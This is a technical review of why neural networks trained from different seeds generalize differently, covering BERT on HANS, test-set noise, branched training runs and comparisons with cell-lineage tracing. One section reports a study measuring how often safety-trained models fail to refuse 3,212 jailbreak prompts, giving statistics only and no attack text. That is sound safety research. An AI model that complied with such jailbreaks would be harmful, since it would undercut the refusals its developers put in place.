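A soup can also score lower than one of its ingredients. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) averaged the main run of a Turkish language model with a branch that had gone through a final learning-rate decay. On a test with 39 answers, the soup scored 71.8%, one answer more than the better ingredient at 69.2%, while the other scored 64.1%. But on TrGLUE, a larger set of Turkish language tasks, the branch alone scored 0.75 points higher than the soup.

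## Seeds that give similar test scores and different generalization

Researchers train one architecture many times with different seeds to find out whether networks with similar test scores solve a task in the same way. They then give the networks a second test designed to distinguish between solutions.

### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". All 100 runs started from the same pretrained checkpoint and differed only in data order and in the initial weights of a small classifier added on top.

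On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 runs labelled the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly and the same 526 wrongly.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. One item asks whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". It does not, but every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, so a network that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. The runs varied widely on items of this kind:

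| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
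| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five kinds together | | 5% | 28% | 55% |

The average run scored below the 50% expected from guessing on every kind of item, while the best runs scored above it on four of the five. Every run scored between 93% and 98% on word-overlap items where the second sentence does follow, so the best runs were not just answering "no" to everything. The spread between runs is also too large to be explained by a shortage of test items. If mistakes were independent, scores on a set of only 100 items would have a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points, but the standard deviation for items with swapped subjects and objects was 17.

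Every run got the passive sentences wrong, so the seed made almost no difference to them. McCoy and colleagues suggest that small random events determine which solution a run reaches, because many solutions fit the MNLI training data equally well.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this kind of problem underspecification because the data and the test score do not determine which of many different networks a run will produce. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes evidence that seeds with nearly equal accuracy differed in their individual predictions and measured biases.

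Later work found that seeds matter in fewer cases than earlier results suggested. On ordinary test data, most of the variation in scores between seeds is noise. On unusual data, whether seeds give different results at all can depend on the training set.

### Different strategies in separate regions

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues took the five of McCoy and colleagues' networks with the best scores on the word-overlap items and the five with the worst, and measured the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs along the straight lines between them in weight space. Networks within each group were linearly connected, but loss barriers separated the two groups. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested instead that networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model end up in a single connected region.

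Juneja and colleagues sorted all the networks into clusters using the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two networks. Suppose the losses at five successive points on the line, including both ends, are 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. The loss never rises above its value at the ends, so the ordinary barrier is zero. But the loss at the third point is 0.15 higher than at the second and fourth, so the convexity gap is 0.15.

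The measure divided the networks into two clusters, and a network's cluster predicted its word-overlap score much better than the sharpness of the loss around it did. The larger cluster contained most of the networks that handled word overlap well, but these networks tended to take a different shortcut, treating every complete clause in a sentence as true. For example, a network that does this labels "The artist slept" as following from "If the artist slept, the actor ran." The networks in the two clusters therefore tend to make different mistakes, and neither cluster has learned the task correctly.

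Networks trained to recognize duplicate questions also formed two clusters, and Juneja and colleagues followed them during fine-tuning. Some networks near the edge of the less successful cluster moved towards the more successful one. Networks near the centre of either cluster settled more firmly into it, so a run's final strategy may be predictable before training ends.

Region and strategy are correlated, but the division is not sharp, and networks near the boundary behaved a little like those on the other side. The clusters also differed in their scores on ordinary MNLI pairs, so the regions may partly reflect ordinary performance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the networks' internal outputs on ordinary MNLI pairs distinguish the two groups. A researcher could therefore detect that two runs had learned different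 strategies without a special test, but would still need one to find out what the strategies were.

### How much of the variation is test-set noise

A seed can score well because it produced a better network or because the network happened to get more of the examples in that test set right. Jordan (2023, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*) distinguished these explanations by training a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the highest- and lowest-scoring seeds were 1.4 percentage points apart.

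Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of networks with the highest scores on one half scored only 0.02 points above the average on the other half. Choosing the best of many seeds would therefore have raised the test score but barely improved the network.

If a run's mistakes on different images are independent, the variance of its test accuracy depends only on how often runs misclassify each image. With *n* images, of which image *i* is misclassified by a share *ε*ᵢ of the runs, it is

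$$V_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points after 64 epochs, and the measured value was 0.149. The small excess gives an estimate of how much the networks would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V_{\text{measured}} - V_{\text{ind}}\right)$$

The estimated standard deviation across seeds is only 0.033 points, down from 0.52 points after 4 epochs. So seeds produce networks of different quality early in training, but the difference nearly disappears as training continues.

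Jordan also shows why the noise is unavoidable, using a property called class-wise calibration: if 30% of runs label a group of images "cat", about 30% of those images really are cats. In a two-class task where a share *q* of runs choose the first class for an image, a random run is then wrong with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), the same expression that gives the share of mixed clones among sister cells. The variance of the mistake on that image is half that, *q*(1 − *q*). If seeds hardly differ in quality, the variance of the test score is about the error rate divided by 2*n*, where *n* is the number of test images. With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points. This formula fitted 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly.

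Two calibrated runs also disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), so they disagree on as many images as each gets wrong. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers closely match this prediction. But the BERT runs got 16% of the MNLI pairs wrong and disagreed on only 6.9%, so they shared many of their mistakes, perhaps because they shared their pretrained weights.

Noise could explain most of the spread in the BERT runs' MNLI scores. Two runs that disagree on 6.9% of labels can differ in correctness on at most 6.9% of sentence pairs. If their mistakes were independent, the test score would have a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points, and the scores of 100 runs would typically span up to 0.9 points. The actual scores spanned 1.2 points.

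The results on HANS are different because its sentences are unlike most of the training data. Jordan found a similar contrast in 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet. The estimated standard deviation between seeds was 0.034 points on images like the training images, but between 0.18 and 0.26 on three collections of unusual images. A network that did well on one of these collections usually had no advantage on another. The exception was two collections that both contained many sketches, where scores were weakly correlated. The seeds therefore differ in which unusual images they handle well, and no seed is better at unusual images in general.

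Some fine-tuning is also unstable on ordinary test data. On a paraphrase task, Jordan estimated a standard deviation between runs of 0.21 points for BERT-Base and 2.08 points for BERT-Large. Training BERT-Large several times and keeping the best network can therefore bring a real improvement.

### Initialization against data order

Researchers have often tried to measure how much of the variation between runs comes from initial weights and how much from data order. Jordan cites three earlier comparisons with conflicting results. Two found that initialization had more effect, at least under some conditions, and the third found that data order did.

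Jordan gave initialization, data order and augmentation separate seeds and varied them one at a time, training 4,000 networks per setting. In short runs, each source contributed part of the variation. After 4 epochs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.45 points when all three varied and 0.38 when only initialization did. After 64 epochs, varying any one of the three gave about as much variation as varying all of them. The standard deviation was 0.160 points when all three varied and 0.158 when only initialization did, a difference that could be due to chance.

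Jordan's results for long runs match those of Summers and Dinneen. Jordan also repeated their test of a tiny change to one weight and found that its effect depends on training length too. After 128 epochs, multiplying a single initial weight by 1.001 caused two networks to disagree on 5.14% of images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. In short runs, the small change caused 7.0–7.5% disagreement, compared with about 8.5% for different seeds.

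### How training sentences decide which rule a seed learns

McCoy and colleagues had suggested that training on more kinds of sentences might make the runs more consistent. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) tested how training data affects small language models that learn to turn statements into questions. They used an artificial grammar with a 72-word vocabulary and trained networks from the same 50 seeds on each version of the data.

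A network can learn either of two rules for this task. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into the correct question. They give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

- The hierarchical rule correctly produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"
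- The linear rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

Every question in the training data had the same answer under both rules, so the question task itself favoured neither. On a second test, where only the hierarchical rule gave the right answers, a network would score 100% if it had learned that rule and 0% if it had learned the linear one.

The networks also trained to copy statements unchanged, and Qin and colleagues varied the statements in this second task. In some, a clause came between the main subject and its verb, as when the subject was "the unicorn that doesn't sing." In others, extra clauses came only at the end.

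All the networks answered the ordinary test questions perfectly, but the rule they learned for questions depended on the statements they had copied in a separate task. When none of those statements had an interrupting clause, all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all of the statements had one, most seeds learned it.

Mixtures of the two kinds of statement made the outcome depend on the seed. Some networks settled on one rule, while others kept switching during training. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by testing each network every 2,000 steps and averaging the change in accuracy between tests:

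$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left|\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|$$

A network that alternated between 20% and 80% would have a value of 0.6, while one that jumped from 0% to 100% once in 150 tests and stayed there would have a value of about 0.007.

Networks with stable accuracy always finished at either 100% or 0% on the second test. With some mixtures, such as one in which 10% of the copied statements lacked an interrupting clause, both results occurred among the 50 seeds, so the distribution of scores was bimodal. Qin and colleagues report a clear split only after excluding the unstable networks, whose final scores depended on when training stopped.

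The measure of stability may be slightly biased towards extreme scores, because a network that answers 60% of the questions correctly by guessing will vary a little from one test to the next, while one that follows a rule consistently will not. But a network that always answered the same 60% correctly would also count as stable, and Qin and colleagues found no stable networks with intermediate scores in this experiment.

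The variety of the copied statements also mattered. Qin and colleagues counted the different grammatical structures in the interrupted statements. With fewer than five, the networks were stable but learned no general rule, applying the hierarchical rule to familiar structures and failing on new ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training became unstable, and with at least 50 the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

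These results show that the amount of variation between seeds depends partly on the data. They come from small networks and an artificial grammar, and Qin and colleagues warn that larger models trained on many tasks may behave differently.

### When the average describes no run

Researchers usually report a mean and a standard deviation over several seeds. If the outcomes are bimodal, the mean may not be close to any network's score. Suppose 30 of 50 networks score 100% on the second test and 20 score 0%. The mean is 60%, which is the share of networks that learned the rule, but no network scores near 60%. The standard deviation is 49 points, so one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from 11% to an impossible 109%.

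Another training procedure could have the same mean accuracy because every network answers a random 60% of the items correctly. The average disagreement between two networks would also be the same. Under this second procedure, two networks differ in correctness on an average of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of items. Under the first, each network gets either every item right or every item wrong, so 48% of pairs differ on every item and 52% differ on none.

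Splitting the test in half, as Jordan did, distinguishes the two procedures. A high score on one half does not predict a high score on the other if every network answers a random 60% correctly, whereas the first score determines the second if each network follows one rule throughout.

With only a few seeds, researchers may also miss one of the outcomes. If 60% of runs learn the rule, three runs will all have the same outcome 28% of the time, and five runs about 9% of the time. If only one run in ten has a certain outcome, researchers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

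The BERT scores are a milder case. Some runs probably had the average score of 28% on the word-overlap items, but that average would be a poor guide to any particular run because scores ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

### Repeating the pretraining

The BERT experiment varied only fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues expected the networks to vary even more if the pretraining were also repeated, but that takes a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues mention that Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten language models, each with 7 billion weights, that differed only in initialization. Each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours on A100s.

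Two public collections contain repeated pretraining runs. MultiBERTs contains BERT models pretrained from several seeds, each fine-tuned several times. PolyPythias (2025) contains text-generating models pretrained from different seeds on the same text. In collections like MultiBERTs, changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement on task predictions than changing the fine-tuning seed did. However, measures of bias shifted with the pretraining seed.

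Chang and colleagues compared repeated pretraining runs by which requests the models refused after safety training. They used public models with about a billion weights, pretrained on 25 data collections with three seeds each. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model comply with a request it should refuse, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

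For each pair of models, they computed the correlation between these rates across the prompts. Because 20 responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore divided the measured correlation *r* by a term based on each model's reliability *ρ*, estimated by comparing two halves of its own responses:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

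For example, a measured correlation of 0.90 between two models with reliabilities of 0.95 becomes 0.95.

| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 |
| Data, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The same order held for all 25 data collections. The drop for a new pretraining seed was slightly larger in models with 150 and 300 million weights. The correlations are high even between unrelated models because all the models received the same kind of safety training and many of the same prompts were difficult for them.

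The pretraining data affected how often a model failed more than which prompts it failed on. Differences between data collections accounted for 49% of the variation in the models' average failure rates, and differences between pretraining runs on the same data accounted for 32%. A researcher who compared two collections using one model from each would have misranked them 23% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each collection.

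A model's pattern of failures also identified its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues matched each model with the one from the other round of safety training whose failures were most similar, and this picked out the correct run among the 75 every time. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, the match was still correct in 98% of cases.

The pretraining seed changed the initial weights and the order of 100 billion tokens, while the later seed changed only the order of a much smaller set of examples. Models with the same pretraining run were in effect late branches from one checkpoint, and such branches tend to agree. The gap between 0.984 and 0.811 therefore does not show that pretraining always matters more than later training.

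Automatic labelling of the responses is another possible source of error. The labelling program missed many refusals, which gave an average failure rate of 53%, compared with a corrected estimate of 28%. But when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses by hand, models from the same pretraining run still agreed more than models from different runs.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

If the seed determined the pattern of failures, a second pretraining run with the same seed should reproduce it. Chang and colleagues repeated one of the public runs twice on their own hardware, with the same initial weights and data order. They then gave all the models the same safety training as before.

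Models from the repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other and with models from the original, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on the same data and 0.985 for models that shared a single pretraining run. Repeating the seed therefore recovered only a small part of the agreement. The two repetitions used the same kind of processor and the same software, yet their models had a correlation of only 0.851, so differences in hardware and software do not explain the result. Small differences in rounding must have separated the runs, as they do in image classifiers.

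One further run used the original run's initial weights with the data order from a run with a different seed, and another used the original run's data order with initial weights from a run with a different seed. The correlation was 0.822 when runs shared only the initial weights or only the data order, and 0.823 when they shared neither. This agrees with Jordan's results for long training runs, where fixing one source of randomness made no detectable difference.

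The small advantage of repeating the whole seed is less certain. It comes from three runs of a single seed, and Chang and colleagues' margins of error account for variation between prompts but not between runs. If the advantage is real, the runs may have stayed similar long enough early in training to acquire something in common.

### What four seeds had in common

Different seeds can also produce networks with much the same internal organization. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four small language models trained from different initial weights with different data orders. Each had about 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, which let the model use earlier tokens to predict the next one.

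Wang and colleagues measured how each head was involved in predicting particular tokens. They considered small changes to a head's weights and calculated how the loss on one token varied with the loss on text in general. This gave 16 numbers for every token. They then used UMAP, which biologists also use to map single-cell RNA data, to place tokens with similar numbers close together.

The four maps were very similar. Tokens that begin words, end words or belong to numbers occupied corresponding places in each map, and the maps developed in similar ways during training. All four models also formed a group of heads that predicts repeated sequences. For example, if "the cat" has appeared earlier in a text, these heads help predict "cat" the next time "the" appears. The models used different heads for such tasks, but this difference may not matter, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily.

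This evidence is compatible with the differences on HANS and in refusals. Wang and colleagues studied the organization behind ordinary predictions, where the BERT runs also agreed on most examples. They did not test whether their four models responded differently to unusual text. Their comparison relies partly on how similar the maps look, and UMAP can distort large distances. They also compared only four very small models, so they could easily have missed a less common kind of organization.

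## What cell clones and branched runs can each establish

Training from many seeds shows how much finished networks can differ, but not when each run's outcome was settled. Splitting clones and branching runs from checkpoints can show when an outcome was settled, because the copies share part of their history. The table compares these two designs with independent seeds and with replicate embryos, where biologists trace the same development in several animals.

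| | Split cell clones | Branched runs | Independent seeds | Replicate embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers copy | One barcoded cell, which divides | One checkpoint | Only the architecture, data and training settings | Donor cells from one engineered line, placed in separate host embryos |
| How exact the copies are | Approximate | Exact, if the checkpoint is complete | Different from the first step | Nearly the same donor genome, different hosts |
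| What varies afterwards | Chance events in the cell and its surroundings | What the researcher chooses, usually data order and augmentation | All training noise | Chance events, cell positions and signals |
| What researchers measure | RNA of some sisters early, cell types of others later | Any property of parent or child, at any step | Usually the finished networks | RNA and barcodes, once per embryo |
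| Number of replicates | A few cells per clone, hundreds of clones | Often two or three per checkpoint, over 300 in one study | From a few to 60,000 | Three per stage in the largest mouse study |
| What stays unknown | Unmeasured contents of the early cells | What other parents would have produced | When the outcome became settled | The RNA of ancestral cells |

### Exact copies and hidden variables

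When sister cells take different fates, they may already have differed at the split in ways that nobody measured. Training runs branched from the same checkpoint start out identical, so unmeasured initial differences can't explain why they diverge.

A full checkpoint also contains everything about the network that can influence the rest of its training, so a property that doesn't show up in a summary such as the loss is still in the checkpoint. By contrast, biologists cannot go back and measure the chromatin of a cell that RNA sequencing has destroyed. Even with a full checkpoint, however, researchers may not recognize the property, because they may not know which pattern to look for among millions of weights.

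### How much of the outcome the parent fixes

The following calculation applies the discordance formula for sister cells to training. It is an illustration with invented probabilities, not a published result.

Suppose each finished network learns either rule A or rule B, and each rule appears in half of all runs. Let *p* be the probability that a child of a given parent learns rule A. If every parent has *p* = 0.5, the two siblings learn different rules in 50% of sibling pairs. If half of the parents have *p* = 0.9 and half have *p* = 0.1, siblings differ in only 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

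Score the outcome as 1 for rule A and 0 for rule B, so that its variance over all children is *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is the average of *p*. As in the mixed-clone test, differences between parents lower the sibling discordance *D* by twice the variance of *p*. The share of the variance that the parent fixes is therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)} = 1 - \frac{D}{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

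With undecided parents the share is zero. In the other case it is 1 − 0.18/0.50, or 64%.

As with mixed clones, the discordance rate does not show how many parents have a settled outcome. No parent in the example is settled, but discordance would also be 18% if 64% of the parents were fully settled, half on each rule, and the rest had even odds of either. Training ten children per parent would distinguish the two cases, because all ten would agree for about 35% of the parents in the first case and 64% in the second.

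Children of a single parent can be used to measure only the variation left after that checkpoint, so estimating how much variance the parent fixes requires many parents. If one parent has *p* = 0.9, its children will show a discordance of 18% whether or not other parents have the same *p*. If every parent has *p* = 0.9, the parent fixes none of the variance, because the architecture and data favour rule A in every run.

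The number of parents also limits precision. With one pair of children from each of ten parents, the estimated share of 64% would have a standard error of about 24 percentage points, compared with about 8 points with a hundred parents.

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports cases in which runs that started from the same pretrained model generalized differently. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained image models to judge whether two shapes were the same, with five runs per configuration that differed only in how the program grouped the training examples. In two configurations, some runs scored much lower than the others on all three test sets of unfamiliar shapes. This happened in two of the five runs with a ResNet-50 and one of the five with a vision transformer.

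The pretrained checkpoint therefore did not determine the outcome in either configuration. But the experiment does not show whether nearly all runs branched from another pretraining run of the same model would have ended up in one group. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs have the same limitation.

### Testing whether the loss misses a settled outcome

A version of the sister-cell test could show whether two parents with the same loss are already heading for different outcomes. The design below is a proposal, not a published protocol:

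1. Train many parents from different seeds, and save a checkpoint of each one when it first reaches a chosen loss.
2. Train at least two children from every checkpoint, with different training noise but the same learning-rate schedule and number of steps.
3. Classify the finished networks with a test that distinguishes between the possible solutions.
4. Compare the discordance of siblings with the discordance of children from different parents.

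If the loss captured everything relevant to the outcome, every parent would have the same *p*, and siblings would disagree as often as unrelated children. If siblings agree more often, their parents must differ in some lasting property that the loss does not capture. For example, if half the parents had *p* = 0.9 and half had *p* = 0.1, siblings would disagree 18% of the time and unrelated children 50% of the time.

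Noisy measurement is a weaker objection for branched runs than for the cell experiments. Recomputing the loss on a fixed set of examples gives practically the same value each time, whereas sequencing captures a different sample of RNA in each cell. Researchers can also match parent checkpoints on a single number, without training a classifier on thousands of genes.

If noise in the final test affects how networks are classified, siblings will disagree more, and the parent will seem to determine less of the outcome than it does. Scoring each sibling on two halves of the test, as Jordan did in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, would show how much of the variation comes from this noise. Parents may also take different numbers of steps to reach the chosen loss, but a constant learning rate before the split would keep their schedules from differing too.

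Researchers could test other summaries in the same way. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) divides training into phases by fitting a statistical model to several measurements of the network. The model assumes that the next phase depends only on the current one. If siblings agreed more often than unrelated children whose parents were in the same phase, the phases would omit something relevant. The paper also reports that sensitivity to the seed depends heavily on the training settings and appears early in training.

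### 278 pretraining runs with similar loss

The closest existing experiment is in Yang and Park (2026), *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small language models that differed only in initial weights and data order. The pretraining text consisted of statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and identified each city only by a code.

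Every model was then fine-tuned on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The outcome was accuracy on problems that mixed cities from both groups. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct, so guessing would score about 6%.

The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 7% to 50%. Differences in loss accounted for only 17% of the variation in accuracy. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that generalized best.

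Yang and Park also matched the loss more strictly. They fine-tuned 266 of the runs from each run's first checkpoint with a loss of about 0.960, for half as long as before. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%. The runs had taken between 230,000 and 656,000 steps to reach that loss. Those that reached it sooner did slightly better, but the difference in steps accounted for only about 14% of the variation in accuracy.

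To find out how much depended on the parent, they fine-tuned some of the finished pretrained models repeatedly with different data orders. The parent accounted for 89.9% of the variance among seven models with 14 children each, and for 73.6% among 43 models with ten children each. The second figure is the better estimate, because Yang and Park had drawn the 43 at random and chosen the seven to cover the whole range of scores. Both figures match a standard formula that allows for chance differences between the parents' averages:

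$$\text{share} = \frac{F-1}{F+n-1}$$

Here *n* is the number of children per parent, and *F* compares the variation between parents with the variation among siblings. For the 43 parents, *F* was 29, which gives 28/38, or 74%.

Some parents nearly determined their children's scores, and others did not. The children of one poor parent all scored between 5% and 10%, while those of one intermediate parent scored between 9% and 31%.

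These experiments fall slightly short of the proposed test. Yang and Park fine-tuned each parent only once when losses were strictly matched, and when they fine-tuned repeatedly, the losses were only similar. But chance in fine-tuning probably explains little of the spread in scores at matched loss, because those scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the same runs' scores after full pretraining. The experiments also measured what a model can learn from a new task, not what it would become if the original training continued.

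A further experiment indicates when the difference arose. Yang and Park combined the initial weights of each of ten runs with the data orders of the other nine. Runs that share only their initial weights are in effect branches from step zero. A run's score did not predict the average score of the others with the same initial weights (correlation −0.12), so the initial weights did not determine the outcome. By the time the loss reached 0.960, the ranking of the runs was largely in place. But each run then continued with its own data order, so a different order from that point might still have changed the ranking.

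### Finding the property that the loss misses

Yang and Park suspected that the parents differed in their representations, the internal values that a network computes for each city. To test this, they took two models that generalized poorly and trained them to reproduce the internal values of one of the best models at the fifth of six layers, keeping this constraint during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed problems rose from near chance to 28% and 27%.

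The poor models still scored 7% after being trained to reproduce the good model's predictions on the pretraining text. Therefore, neither those predictions nor the loss captured whatever made the good model better. This was a direct intervention, like the Zfp281 experiment in fibroblasts, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation.

The checkpoint contained information about which models would be good parents, but the researchers could extract only part of it and found no reliable way to recognize a good parent from its weights. Their best predictor read an answer to the new task from the model's internal values before fine-tuning. Its top-ranked tenth of models included seven of the 15 best, compared with one or two expected by chance.

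The transfer also worked in Pythia, a family of public language models, on questions that require combining two facts. In a model with 160 million weights, copying internal values from a better pretraining run raised accuracy from 22% to 40%, while holding the model to its own original values raised it only to 26%. It is unknown whether pretraining runs of much larger models differ in the same way.

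Models trained with different optimizers can also reach similar losses but differ in accuracy on later tasks. *Nexus* (2026) compares its optimizer with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on language models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. At the smaller size, both reached an average pretraining loss of 1.818, but accuracy on later tasks was 24.1% with Nexus and 22.4% with AdamW. At the larger size, the losses were 1.602 with Nexus and 1.607 with AdamW, and the accuracies were 40.3% and 37.4%. Because the runs used different optimizers, the comparison does not show how much runs with the same loss would differ by chance alone.

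### Replicate embryos and independent seeds

Replicate embryos are closer to independent seeds than to branched runs, because each one develops separately from the start. *Comprehensive Lineage Tracing Maps the Landscape of Cell Fate Decisions* (Colgan, Koblan and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 mouse embryos using PEtracer, a recorder that writes short, predetermined marks into the genome at 105 sites as the cells divide. PEtracer uses prime editing, which largely avoids the double-strand DNA breaks that make Cas9 toxic to cells.

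Researchers added engineered stem cells to host embryos at the four-to-eight-cell stage, then sequenced whole embryos every half day from day 7.5 to day 10 of development. They sequenced three embryos at each stage except the last, when they sequenced one. On average, they recovered 44% of an embryo's cells. The trees contain more than 1.4 million descendants of the added cells. About 75% of the branches carry at least one edit, so the trees resolve about the same share of the divisions.

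The trees were very similar across embryos. In the three embryos from day 9.5, Colgan and colleagues estimated how recently each pair of 80 cell types had shared ancestors, and the estimates differed by less than six hours between embryos. The number of founding groups for each cell type and when their fates became restricted were also consistent.

Such regularity can arise even if individual cells' fates are not settled early. If each of 1,000 cells independently has a 30% chance of adopting some fate, the share that adopts it will usually be between 27% and 33%, even though no single cell's fate is predictable. Cells in an embryo also respond to their position and to signals from their neighbours, which helps keep the proportions steady. A training run produces only one network, so if a chance event sends it to one solution, there are no other networks to average out the effect.

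Sampling three embryos per stage can miss rare outcomes. If an outcome occurs in one embryo in ten, a sample of three will include no case of it 73% of the time.

The trees also allow a version of the mixed-clone test inside an embryo. Colgan and colleagues examined groups of related cells from the neural crest, a migrating population that forms much of the nervous system outside the brain and spinal cord. Of the groups that had produced mature neurons, 26% contained both sensory neurons and autonomic neurons, which control the internal organs. This share would be expected if related cells adopted the two fates independently, so there was no sign of an inherited bias.

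The result was different for axial progenitors, cells at the tail end of the embryo that produce both spinal cord and muscle-forming tissue. Only 21% of their groups were mixed, fewer than expected. An inherited bias would explain this, but so would similar surroundings. Biologists can separate sister cells in a culture to distinguish between these explanations, but they cannot do so inside an embryo.

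The trees reveal histories that RNA alone would not. Heart cells from the left and right ventricles have similar RNA counts but are not closely related. The cells that line blood vessels formed a single group on the RNA map, even though they came from at least six tissues, with the largest source contributing 34%. Their RNA kept faint traces of these origins. However, like other trees built from edited barcodes, these do not record the ancestors' RNA.

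### Forked runs as tests of causes

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls spawning a "forked-run experiment" and presents it mainly as a way to test causes, with training noise as only one of the factors researchers can change. The review cites work by Achille and colleagues in which degraded training data caused permanent deficits only if the network saw the data early in training.

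Olsson and colleagues modified language models so that a single layer could find repeated sequences and predict what followed them, which normally takes two layers. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text, which they otherwise do not, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. This is good evidence that the mechanism causes the ability to use earlier text. But the modified and unmodified models had different architectures, so they did not start as exact copies, as runs branched from one checkpoint do.

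The review warns that an explanation of how a network works at one checkpoint may not hold at another, and suggests testing it on neighbouring checkpoints and other seeds. It also notes that nearly all evidence for early signs of later behaviour is retrospective, because researchers find a mechanism in the finished network and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. Spawning allows a stricter test: predicting the children's outcomes from the parent before the children are trained.

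### Where the comparison fails

One search of preprints found no comparison of branched training runs with barcoded cell clones, but it did not cover forums or other websites, so one may exist. Some authors borrow related terms. For example, *Neural Lineage* (2024) uses "lineage" for the relation between a parent network and the networks fine-tuned from it, and trains a program to detect it.

*A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks* (2023) compares learning in a memory-storing network with Waddington's picture of development, in which a cell rolls down a branching landscape. In the network, the landscape changes as the memories interact. The paper does not use cell clones or lineage tracing.

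The comparison is weakest where cells affect one another. *Mechanistic models of cell-fate transitions from single-cell data* (2021) describes the cells that form the vulva of the worm *C. elegans*. These cells respond to a signal from a nearby anchor cell and also signal to each other through a receptor called Notch. One cell's fate therefore changes the probabilities of its neighbours' fates, so the discordance formula fails. Sibling runs don't affect one another, so the formula holds for them as long as each receives its own random noise.

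Cells also compete for space and nutrients, and unequal growth biases clonal data. Training runs avoid this bias because each finished network counts once, regardless of how its training went. Selective reporting could introduce a similar bias, for example if researchers discard failed runs and some parent checkpoints produce more failures than others.

A cell's surroundings can matter more than its ancestry. Colgan and colleagues found that closely related cells often ended up on both sides of the boundary between midbrain and hindbrain, with different RNA on each side. Researchers can give sibling training runs exactly the same data, but sister cells grown in the same culture medium no longer receive the signals that would have guided them in the embryo.
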